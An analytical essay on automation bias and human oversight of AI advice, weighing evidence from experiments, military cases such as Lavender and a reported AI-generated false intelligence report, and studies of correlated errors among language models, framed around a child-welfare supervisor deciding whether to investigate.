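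Both groups had the same right to ignore the advice, so that right cannot explain why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets' military education and training with AI made the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The public also took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI advice familiar, while the cadets took it in 2025. The experiment tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they miss what an adviser leaves out, which was also a serious problem in Skitka's simulation.

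### The effort of checking

The argument from responsibility assumes that someone who is free to reject advice will feel responsible for the result. In Skitka's simulation, students who felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Skitka and her colleagues compare this to social loafing, people's tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. They also suggest that people make decisions in the least demanding way and tend to obey a computer as they would an authority.

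An office might try to prevent automation bias by ordering its staff to check the AI's advice. Skitka tested this approach in a later simulation with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the aid's recommendations, and others that they must. A third group also learned about automation bias and the errors it leads to. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside every recommendation.

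The order to verify, the on-screen reminder and the second crew member made no significant difference. Students who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong recommendations, an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 for those who only knew that they could verify. But they missed as many events as the others when the aid gave no prompt.

A little extra work can also discourage people from disagreeing. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. Those participants marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy did not fall. An office that asks for written reasons with every override, as Allegheny County did, should probably expect fewer overrides, both good and bad. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants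 had no consistent effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Attitudes to AI mattered more. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but they also raised more false alarms.

One objection to much of this evidence is that the participants had nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that several studies that found automation bias used online workers, who earn more by working fast, on tasks they knew nothing about, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Of seven studies in which experts did tasks from their own work, three found only weak automation bias and four found none. This is a good reason not to apply percentages from students to supervisors. Professionals may still be at risk, though, because Dratsch's radiologists were reading mammograms, which is their job,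 and many of them made serious errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and duration seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. It also notes that studies rarely follow people for long enough to show whether their habits change permanently. This reading seems fair, and it does not single out the formal right to ignore advice as a factor.

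### When there is no time to check

The best-known reports of decision makers who lacked the time to check an AI's advice concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected Hamas members. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts an investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which reported that early in the war personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. According to early reporting, officers also spent only seconds on each target.

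The Israeli military has denied using an AI system to identify militants, and has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues write that the reports of decisions being made within seconds were likely incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

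These accounts imply different causes for the errors. If officers had seconds per target, their right to reject a name was nearly useless. Suppose ten names in every hundred are wrong and a proper check takes 20 minutes. An officer can't tell which ten are wrong without checking all hundred, which takes about 33 hours. If instead commanders had decided in advance how much doubt to tolerate, an officer who approved a doubtful name was following policy, and more time and vigilance would have changed little.

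Speed is also a major reason armed forces want such systems. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in a US Army corps, using the Maven Smart System to help find and identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. Some of the eliminated work was surely clerical, but an organisation that saves that much labour has fewer people left to question a recommendation.

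Pressure can also lead people to reject a machine's advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Five years earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had disregarded a computer warning of an American missile launch, and he was right. People cite Petrov as the reason to keep a human in the loop, but the crew of the *Vincennes* used the same freedom to reject a computer's output.

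A short deadline does less harm if the check is short. The West Point cadets had seconds, but they only had to compare a few features of an aircraft with a guide, while the supervisor has two minutes for forty pages.

### The right to intervene can increase use

So far, the freedom to ignore AI advice looks like a weak safeguard against automation bias. It may also make people more willing to use an AI adviser. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice*, cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey as evidence that people resist an algorithm less when they keep some control over the final decision. This is useful when the algorithm forecasts well, but it also means that a right meant to protect people from a system can lead more people to use it.

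Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested both effects together in an experiment they summarise in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. It is one of the few experiments with a group that could not intervene. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how well other people had done in a maths test from short personal profiles of them. The students could get an estimate from another person or from a statistical model that Dietvorst and his colleagues had built. The researchers chose human estimates almost identical to the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate.

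When students had to accept the algorithm's estimate unchanged, 66 percent chose to use the algorithm. When they could adjust the estimate, that share rose by seven percentage points and they felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. The adjustments also didn't work as a safeguard should, because students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust a bad estimate, they tended to change it by less.

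One possible reason is that the students could not tell which estimates were bad. A person needs a fairly good idea of the right answer to see that a forecast is 40 points off, and a short profile of a stranger does not provide it. The call screeners in Allegheny County, who could look up a family's real history, noticed many of the scores that a software fault had distorted. Sele and Chugunova say that the trade-off between use and accuracy probably depends on how reliable the system is, how expert the person is, and whether she can examine the inputs. Their result shows only that adding a right to adjust, with no other change, can increase both use and error.

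### Too much and too little reliance in the same person

The same decision makers can trust a machine too much in some ways and too little in others. Skitka's students underrated their aid but still followed most of its bad recommendations. Agarwal's radiologists counted some evidence twice while giving the AI's predictions too little weight.

The pension experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests how one habit can produce both errors. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed each person one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, both based on the same product information. Participants could keep their first choice, and 19 percent did. Of those who changed something, 95 percent moved towards the portfolio they happened to see, and on average they went about half the way.

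Across the whole group, people's final portfolios reflected about 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations. The recommendation changed how much risk people took, with no detectable change in the return they could expect for that risk. Adding a sentence or two of reasoning to the recommendation made no reliable difference. The AI models date from spring 2024, and because no portfolio was the correct answer, the experiment cannot show that anyone relied too much on the advice. It does show that the recommendation people received by chance determined a good part of their risk, even though they were free to ignore it.

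Participants also overrated their own judgement. About 27 percent believed that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3 percent had such a portfolio. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14 percent of the way from that portfolio to the AI's, compared with 26 percent for everyone else. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after the decision, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

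Always moving halfway toward the AI's estimate can lead to too little reliance in one case and too much in another. Suppose the supervisor does this and investigates when she reaches 45 percent. For one child, she starts at 20 percent and the AI correctly estimates 60. She ends at 40 and closes the case, so she has under-relied. For another child, she correctly starts at 30 percent, but the AI estimates 70 because of a stranger's records. She ends at 50 and investigates, so she has over-relied. An observer who saw only one of the cases would call her either stubborn or gullible, even though she gave the AI the same weight both times.

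The West Point experiment also seems to point to a large under-reliance problem. Kahn and colleagues classify about 45 percent of the rounds they counted, in both groups, as rejections of correct AI advice, far more than the rounds in which people followed wrong advice. That figure may be too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their 1,592 rounds for the public are about as many as one would expect if they had included every easy round with AI advice. If so, many of the supposed rejections came from people who already had the right answer and no reason to switch.

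Studies that compare a person advised by an AI with the AI alone provide stronger evidence that people reject too much good advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone and on later work. When an AI system is more accurate than a person, its advice usually makes the person more accurate, but the two together often do worse than the system alone. The article gives examples from medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching. It suggests that people override good advice because they want to contribute, underestimate the system, and trust human judgement more.

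It is hard to improve on an accurate adviser by overriding it. Suppose the AI's recommendation is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the supervisor overrides half of the ten wrong ones and a tenth of the 90 right ones. She is five times as likely to reject bad advice as good, a better ratio than most people in these experiments achieved. Yet she corrects five errors and introduces nine, which leaves 86 right decisions instead of the 90 the AI would have made alone. To break even, she would have to be nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the AI were right in only 70 of 100 cases, she would have to be about 2.3 times as likely.

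As with needless bail, whether her changes do more good than harm depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the five errors she corrects would have left children in danger, and the nine she introduces are needless visits to families who were coping, most people would think the changes worthwhile.

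## What changes when human advice is available alongside the AI?

If a supervisor overrides good AI advice along with bad, a colleague's opinion may help her tell the two apart. It also gives her a third opinion to combine with her own and the AI's, so the AI's estimate counts for less.

### How a second adviser dilutes the first

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, describe a decision maker who averages all the estimates she has, weighted by how precise she believes each one to be. Precision means one divided by the variance of a source's errors, so a source whose errors she believes to be small gets a large weight. With one adviser, her final estimate is:

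(own estimate + r₁ × first adviser's estimate) ÷ (1 + r₁)

With a second adviser, it becomes:

(own estimate + r₁ × first adviser's estimate + r₂ × second adviser's estimate) ÷ (1 + r₁ + r₂)

Each r is the precision she attributes to that adviser divided by the precision she attributes to her own first estimate. An r of 1 means she trusts the adviser as much as herself.

Suppose the supervisor gives equal weight to her own estimate and each adviser's. She puts the chance of serious harm to the boy at 40 percent and the AI puts it at 80, so she ends at 60. If a colleague then says 40, the AI's weight falls from a half to a third and the average drops to 53.3 percent. If her office investigates only at 55 percent or above, she would have investigated before hearing from the colleague but would not afterward.

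A colleague who agreed with the AI would also reduce the AI's weight to a third, but the supervisor would end at 66.7 percent because both estimates would move her in the same direction. Her decision would be closer to the AI's recommendation even though the AI's estimate had less weight in it.

This way of averaging works well only if the advice is independent, meaning that the advisers used different sources and formed their opinions without seeing each other's. A colleague who has already seen the AI's 80 percent, or has asked an AI himself, deserves less weight than the formula gives him.

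A rival source also gives an adviser a reason to exaggerate. Liu and Sinchaisri work out what an adviser should recommend to bring the decision maker to a particular figure. Suppose the county controls the displayed estimate and wants the supervisor to end at 60 percent. If she consults nobody else, it should display 80. If she is certain to ask a colleague who will say 40, it should display 100. If she asks him half the time, the county's best choice is about 86, and she ends at 63 percent when she doesn't ask and 55 when she does. In the paper, the rival is a personal AI assistant, whose answers an adviser can often predict by asking it the same question. A colleague is harder to predict, and the county could offset only the part of his opinion that it foresaw. But an inflated estimate would mislead any supervisor who took it at face value.

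### Obtaining advice and giving it weight

To see how people combine advice in practice, Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 participants play the City Manager Game online as part of a university course. In each round, participants forecast a figure for a city, such as the number of applications to a grant programme, then saw advice the researchers had fixed beforehand and revised their forecast. The game presented the advice as coming from the city's own decision-support system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert.

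When participants saw only one recommendation, they gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to the enterprise AI and 0.55 each to the personal AI and the human expert. These estimates are rough; the 95 percent interval for the enterprise AI runs from 0.42 to 0.79. When Liu and Sinchaisri instead averaged each person's weight on advice, the order reversed, with 0.38 for the enterprise AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The results are therefore not good evidence that people trusted one source more than another.

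When both AI recommendations appeared together, the enterprise AI's weight fell to 0.37 and the personal AI got 0.28. Participants' own first forecasts kept a weight of 0.35, the same as when the enterprise AI appeared alone. Given the weights from the single-source rounds, the precision formula implies that participants' weight on their own forecasts should have dropped to about 0.25, leaving the enterprise AI with about 0.46. The difference could be due to chance or to the particular forecasting tasks. But it fits the older finding that people favour their own opinions, and it suggests that a second adviser may take weight mainly from the first and do little to reduce the weight the supervisor gives her own first impression. Participants never saw the human expert's forecast beside an AI's, so the game cannot show whether a human adviser would take the same share.

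Advice can't affect a decision if the decision maker never gets it. In ten rounds of the game, participants could see the personal AI's recommendation only if they typed a code within a time limit. They got the advice in 51 percent of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25 percent when it had ten, although they tried in 42 percent of the ten-character rounds. When the limit for the longest code was eight seconds, more than half of the attempts failed.

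A rough calculation combines these two steps. If people obtain advice half the time and give it a weight of 0.28 when they have it, its average weight across all rounds is 0.14. If they obtain it a quarter of the time, the average is 0.07. The calculation assumes that people who look for advice use it the same way as people who see it automatically, which may well be wrong.

Participants also varied widely around the average. Of the 69, 20 never obtained the personal AI's advice in those ten rounds, and three obtained it every time. Similarly, an office could count a colleague's opinion as a safeguard when many of its supervisors never ask for one. The colleague who took the call about the boy may be on another call, and a supervisor with two minutes per case won't wait.

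### Second opinions on every case

To avoid this problem, some offices give the supervisor a second opinion on every case. In three experiments, Lu and colleagues tested whether this helps. Their participants were crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Each participant judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that was right on 15 of them. The second opinions came from other crowd workers who had judged the reviews earlier without seeing the AI's answers.

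In the first experiment, a control group saw only the AI's advice. The other groups also saw an opinion from a worker who agreed with the AI 77 percent, about half, or 30 percent of the time. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from another AI model, although in both cases the opinions came from the same pool of workers. In the third, participants saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button to request one.

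The table compares each group with participants who had only the AI's advice. Effect sizes are in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| Experiment | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: 428 people, opinion always shown | Fell in all three groups (0.26 to 0.44) | Rose in all three groups (0.14 to 0.22) | No significant change |
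| Second: 516 people, opinion always shown, from a "worker" or an "AI" | Fell in three of four groups | Rose in all four groups | Fell in two of four groups |
| Third: 336 people, opinion on request | No significant change | Rose in both groups (0.12 and 0.16) | No significant change |

Second opinions on every case made people follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In the group whose second opinions came from workers who often agreed with the AI, participants followed wrong AI advice 12 percentage points less often and rejected right advice 6 points more often. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so over 20 reviews the second opinions prevented about 0.6 mistakes and caused about 0.9. At those rates, they would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude more generally that constant second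 opinions are more likely to do harm when the AI is more accurate.

Lu and colleagues also analysed individual reviews. Their estimates for a typical participant and review in the first experiment imply that a dissenting second opinion put people off right advice nearly as much as wrong advice. When the AI was right, people without a second opinion followed it 87 percent of the time. This fell to 67 percent when a worker who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it on that review. When the AI was wrong, the same kind of disagreement cut the figure from 79 to 55 percent.

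A worker's disagreement with the AI was often a poor reason to doubt it. The workers who seldom agreed with the AI were right on only about 42 percent of the reviews, worse than a coin toss. When one of them disagreed with the AI, the AI was right 74 percent of the time, almost exactly its record on all 20 reviews, so the disagreement did not help identify its mistakes. Yet these workers' opinions reduced over-reliance the most. A fall in over-reliance therefore does not prove that people have become better at spotting the AI's mistakes, because they may simply trust it less.

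In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues found no significant effect of telling participants that an opinion came from a person rather than an AI model. But accuracy fell significantly when workers who often agreed with the AI were presented as another AI model, and when workers who seldom agreed with it were presented as people. No clear pattern connects these two results.

The best reason to be careful with these results is the participants' speed. They spent about five to eight seconds on each task, so most of them cannot have properly read film reviews of nearly 300 words. The experiments may mostly show how people combine advisers when they have hardly any opinion of their own. The AI was also a small language model trained to sort reviews, much weaker than the systems available in 2026. A supervisor who has read the file and is deciding about a child has more reason to ask which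 adviser is right, but the experiments still show what could happen when she has no time to work that out.

### Second opinions on request

Lu and colleagues hoped that people who could ask for a second opinion would do so mainly when the AI was wrong. But in the third experiment, participants with this option rejected correct AI advice more often on average than the control group did. That average includes the majority who never asked for an opinion. Only 34 percent asked at least once when the workers available to give opinions usually agreed with the AI, and 39 percent did when those workers seldom agreed with it.

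Lu and colleagues found a more hopeful result among 31 people who requested opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI. They matched each person with someone from the control group of similar age, education and other characteristics. The 31 people followed wrong AI advice 47 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for their matches, and did not reject right advice significantly more often. Their accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for their matches, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 44 people who requested opinions from workers who seldom agreed with the AI also followed wrong advice less often, but they rejected right advice more often.

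This is weak evidence for offering second opinions on request. The matched comparison was exploratory, and people who choose to ask may differ from others in ways that a questionnaire doesn't measure. Those who asked were also only slightly better than chance at choosing when to do so. In the more successful group, they requested an opinion on 51 percent of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47 percent of those it got right.

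The quality of the opinions probably explains more of the result. Workers who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with 40 percent of its wrong answers and only 18 percent of its right ones, so their disagreement was a sign that the AI might be wrong. Which colleague a supervisor asks may therefore matter more than when she asks.

### Do people follow an AI or a person more readily?

A supervisor who gives a colleague's opinion extra weight because it comes from a human will reduce the AI's influence, even when the colleague knows less about the case. The evidence for such a preference is mixed. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that members of the public followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimates about an image and forecasts of songs' popularity and of romantic attraction. The preference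 for algorithmic advice held whether people saw the two kinds of advice together or separately.

The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among experienced forecasters, who relied on the algorithm less than the public did and were less accurate as a result. A supervisor is an experienced professional with an estimate of her own, so she may not prefer the AI as readily as the public did.

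Whether people prefer AI or human advice depends partly on the task. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave crowd workers identical advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from people. Participants moved a slider between two possible answers, saw the advice, and could then move the slider again. The researchers counted participants as heeding the advice if they then moved the slider by at least the width of its knob.

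| Task | Heeded "human" advice | Heeded "AI" advice | Which participants expected to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| Identifying a city from a photo | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Guessing income from census data | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |
| Spotting sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | Humans |

Vodrahalli and colleagues explain these results with a two-stage model in which people first decide whether to heed advice, and then how far to move towards it. The label affected whether people heeded the advice, and they were more likely to heed the source they thought was better at the task. Among those who changed their answers, the label did not significantly affect how far they moved.

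In the model, an average weight on advice of 0.25 could mean that every supervisor moves a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate, or that one in four adopts it completely while the others ignore it. In the second case, the outcome for a family would depend heavily on which supervisor was on duty. The City Manager Game adds an earlier stage, in which the decision maker must obtain advice before she can use it.

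The effect of prior belief is less certain than the table suggests. In one follow-up, Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the same advice about paintings was 65 or 95 percent accurate instead of 80, and participants' beliefs about which source was better no longer consistently predicted their behaviour. The researchers also tested 37 dermatologists, who decided from photographs whether to biopsy a skin lesion. Whether the advice was labelled as human or AI, the doctors heeded it about 30 percent of the time, and their accuracy rose from about 68 to 74 percent. More experienced doctors heeded advice less often. The human adviser was a stranger, though, and doctors might respond differently to a colleague they have known for years.

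A colleague also talks differently from an AI system. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote advice in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and a member of an online forum, keeping the facts, figures, recommendations and main reasons the same. 285 American adults then rated the advice with a correct label, a false label or no label.

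Participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. The differences were small to medium, at 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. Without labels, the planner's style still scored higher on eight measures, with the largest difference, 0.60, in how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation. People found the forum style easier to read than the AI's but thought its author knew less, and they were no more willing to rely on it.

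This helps explain why the source mattered so little to the film reviewers. Their second opinion was just the word "positive" or "negative", which reads the same from a person or a machine. The supervisor's colleague explains his view by talking about this boy and this mother, and the supervisor may find him more convincing than the score even if his view rests on no more information. Kapadia and colleagues measured ratings of written advice, so their results don't show how much this would change real decisions.

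### Looking for agreement

A supervisor with several advisers can choose whom to ask and then whose advice to follow. Either choice can help her confirm what she already believes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) cites work on public-sector decisions by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), who use the term "selective adherence". For the supervisor, this would mean accepting the AI's score when it fits her view of a family and disregarding it when it doesn't.

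Following whichever adviser agrees with you can work well, at least when the advice is independent. Suppose that the supervisor alone would be right in 70 of 100 cases, the AI in 80 and a colleague in 70, with unrelated errors. She keeps her own view unless both advisers disagree with it, which amounts to a majority vote among the three when there are only two possible decisions. The advisers correct about 17 of her 30 wrong views and talk her out of about four of her 70 right ones. She ends up right in about 83 cases, slightly more than the 80 she would get right by always following the AI.

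She needs to consult the colleague only in the 38 cases where she and the AI disagree, because when they agree they already form a majority. If people voted this way, an office short of time could seek second opinions only for those disagreements and reach the same decisions as if it had sought one every time.

The benefit disappears if she seeks out colleagues who agree with her. If she always asks a friend who thinks exactly as she does, she never changes her mind and is right in 70 cases, compared with 80 if she had followed the AI. If she instead asks up to three independent colleagues and stops at the first who agrees with her, she is right in about 78 cases. When she is wrong, she has a 66 percent chance of finding at least one supporter, compared with 30 percent if she asks only one colleague. Her colleagues give honest opinions, but she still does worse than the AI alone because she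 stops asking as soon as one of them agrees.

People don't always choose the adviser most likely to agree with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people in the United States and Britain about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For a person who valued care for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because it would show care for the friend. The second also recommended the party, but because it would help the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for the friend also meant not overextending oneself.

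Participants then chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40 percent of choices, they picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of the decision those values favoured. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and that decision in 31 percent, and the one that matched only the decision in 29 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may seek advice partly to consider alternatives.

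That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people welcome disagreement when they have already made up their minds. Park and colleagues inferred which decision participants favoured from a questionnaire about values and never asked them what they would do, so some who chose the "opposite" adviser may have agreed with it all along. The study also measured whom people would ask for advice, and people can ask someone who disagrees with them and then ignore the advice.

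The preference faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the replies first. The adviser with the opposite recommendation had previously been chosen more often than the one that matched participants in both respects, but it now trailed by about 6 percentage points. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, and no adviser was a clear favourite. Participants could now also choose no adviser, and did so 12 percent of the time when they would only consult the adviser and 38 percent when it would act for them. People with the strongest value preferences declined to consult any adviser 17 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those with the weakest. If supervisors behave the same way, those with the firmest views may be the least likely to ask for a second opinion.

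### When a human adviser corrects the AI and when he supplies an excuse

A colleague's disagreement with the AI is a useful warning only if he disagrees more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. How much more often depends on the AI's accuracy, as it does for the supervisor's own overrides. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, the colleague would have to be nine times as likely to object to a wrong recommendation as to a right one for his objection alone to imply a 50% chance that the AI is wrong.

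Few people are that good at spotting errors from the same evidence the AI used. So when the colleague objects, the supervisor should usually recheck the file and decide based on what she finds.

The colleague can do much more if he knows something the AI doesn't. In the boy's case, he has spoken to the teacher and knows about the mother's lost job and the aunt's meals. A score based on old administrative records would miss both facts. The supervisor can check them with one phone call, and if they are true, she has a good reason to think the score of 17 overstates the danger. The call screeners in Allegheny County had the same kind of advantage when they caught the faulty scores.

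Suppose instead that the supervisor has already decided to close the case when she sees the score. She walks past the colleague who took the call and asks another, who has often complained about the tool. He says it always scores families like this one too high. He hasn't read the file, and he would have given the same answer even if the boy had been in serious danger, so his opinion should not change her estimate. But it gives her an excuse to ignore the score and someone to share the blame with if she is wrong.

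Both conversations could appear in the case record as a score of 17, a colleague who advised against investigating, and a supervisor who agreed with him. A reviewer could tell them apart only if the record also showed what the colleague knew, whether he had seen the score, and who else the supervisor had asked.

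## What if the human advisers have used AI themselves?

Suppose the colleague who took the call about the hungry boy pastes his notes into a chatbot and sends the supervisor its recommendation as his own. She then has two opinions from machines but thinks one came from a person.

Many professional advisers already use AI. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, cite a 2023 UNESCO survey in which 40 percent of judges, lawyers and other court staff had used ChatGPT or something similar for work. Most used it to look up legal information or draft documents, so the figure doesn't show how many pass on a chatbot's opinion as their own.

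### What agreement is worth

A second adviser is useful only to the extent that their advice is independent of the first adviser's. Suppose an AI and a human colleague are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they work independently, they are both right in 64 of 100 cases and both wrong in 4, so when they agree, they are right 94 percent of the time (64 of 68 cases).

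Now suppose the colleague copies the AI in half of the cases. The two are both right in 72 cases and both wrong in 12, so a shared answer is right 86 percent of the time. If he always copies, it is right 80 percent of the time, the same as the AI alone. With p for each adviser's accuracy and c for the share of cases in which the colleague copies, the chance that a shared answer is right is:

(c × p + (1 − c) × p²) ÷ (c + (1 − c) × (p² + (1 − p)²))

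Copying matters more when the danger is rare. The last column of the table shows a case where one in ten children is in serious danger and both advisers say a particular child is one of them.

| Colleague copies the AI | They agree | Shared answer is right (even odds) | Child is in danger (one in ten at risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 94% | 64% |
| In half of cases | 84% | 86% | 40% |
| Always | 100% | 80% | 31% |

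A supervisor who mistakes a copied opinion for an independent one would believe the chance of danger is 64 percent when it is 31 percent. She would make the same mistake, with the same numbers, if she counted five earlier referrals twice, once in the file and again in the score.

The second column shows that the more the colleague copies, the more often he and the AI agree. A manager could easily take that for a sign that both are reliable, so the office might not notice the copying. Disagreement is still as informative, because the colleague can only disagree when he has worked out his own answer, but it becomes rarer, falling from 32 cases in 100 to 16 and then to none.

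The formula assumes the colleague copies the AI at random. But he probably copies most when a case is hard and he has no view of his own. The AI is probably less accurate on those cases, so his agreement would be least informative when the supervisor most wants a second opinion.

### The Chinese ship

The supervisor can at least ask her colleague how he reached his view. A commander who receives a written report from an analyst he has never met may have no reason to ask. Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, September 2026) describes a case of this kind. The story relies on four unnamed sources, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays their account.

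In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command put intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.

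The military had aircraft in the air and armed personnel preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Keating notes that the public account doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how the error was discovered. The Pentagon and the command's Pacific branch, which supplied the original intelligence, did not respond to CNN. Other outlets have mostly retold CNN's story, so they add little evidence for it.

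If the account is right, the officers in charge were entitled to disregard an AI's output but could not exercise that right, because they did not know the output came from an AI. If they had known, they could have asked what the chatbot's answer was based on before they sent up aircraft. Instead, the answer came in a format that, according to Ynetnews, military decision makers are used to treating as reliable, so they would naturally have given it the weight they give to a trained analyst's work.

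Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That seems fair to say of the analyst, but the officers who acted on the report thought they were trusting a colleague's work. Training them to be sceptical of AI would have done little good unless they also knew where to apply that scepticism.

AI may not have been the only problem. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from or to tell colleagues how uncertain it was. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. Somebody did stop the operation in time, so the freedom to decide against the report had some value. That is much more reassuring if a routine check prompted the closer look than if someone happened to have doubts.

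### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A supervisor with no colleague to ask might consult a second AI, as participants in the City Manager Game could. If she does have a colleague, that colleague might use a different chatbot from the county's. In either case, the second opinion would help if the two systems made unrelated errors.

The copying formula also covers this case. When two advisers are equally accurate, c equals the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the advisers always err together. So a second AI whose errors correlate at 0.5 with the first's is worth as much as a colleague who copies the first AI in half of cases.

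For some of the strongest recent models, the correlation is about that high. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two AI-written responses was better, on 400 pairs with a trusted answer. Each model was right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, even though the models come from different companies. On a second set of 300 pairs, where their accuracy averaged 71 percent, the correlation was 0.60.

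With 80 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives an 85 percent chance that a shared answer is right, compared with 94 percent for independent advisers. If each model is right 92 percent of the time, a shared answer is wrong about 5 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent if their errors were unrelated.

Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation into an effective number of independent advisers. For n advisers whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is:

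n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The three models score 1.4 on a measure of how much independent information they provide. Hossain and colleagues warn that this score does not predict how accurate a majority vote would be.

A weaker model may be more independent but still a poor adviser. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, openly available models. Eleven models of both kinds were equivalent to 3.8 independent advisers, but their majority vote was less accurate than the three leading models alone, at 91.5 percent of the 400 pairs compared with 93.3 percent.

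Older models also made many of the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random guessing would give 33 percent. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even after accounting for which company made them.

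*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Four models from different developers agreed on a wrong answer in only 6 of 198 hard science problems and none of 530 maths problems. Two of the six were correct answers in a different format. In one of the others, all four models gave an energy per mole while the answer key gave it per gram, so they seem to have shared a convention. But these models had to write out their answers, and there are many ways to get a chemistry problem wrong. The supervisor has only two options, investigating or closing the case, so two AIs that are both wrong will always agree.

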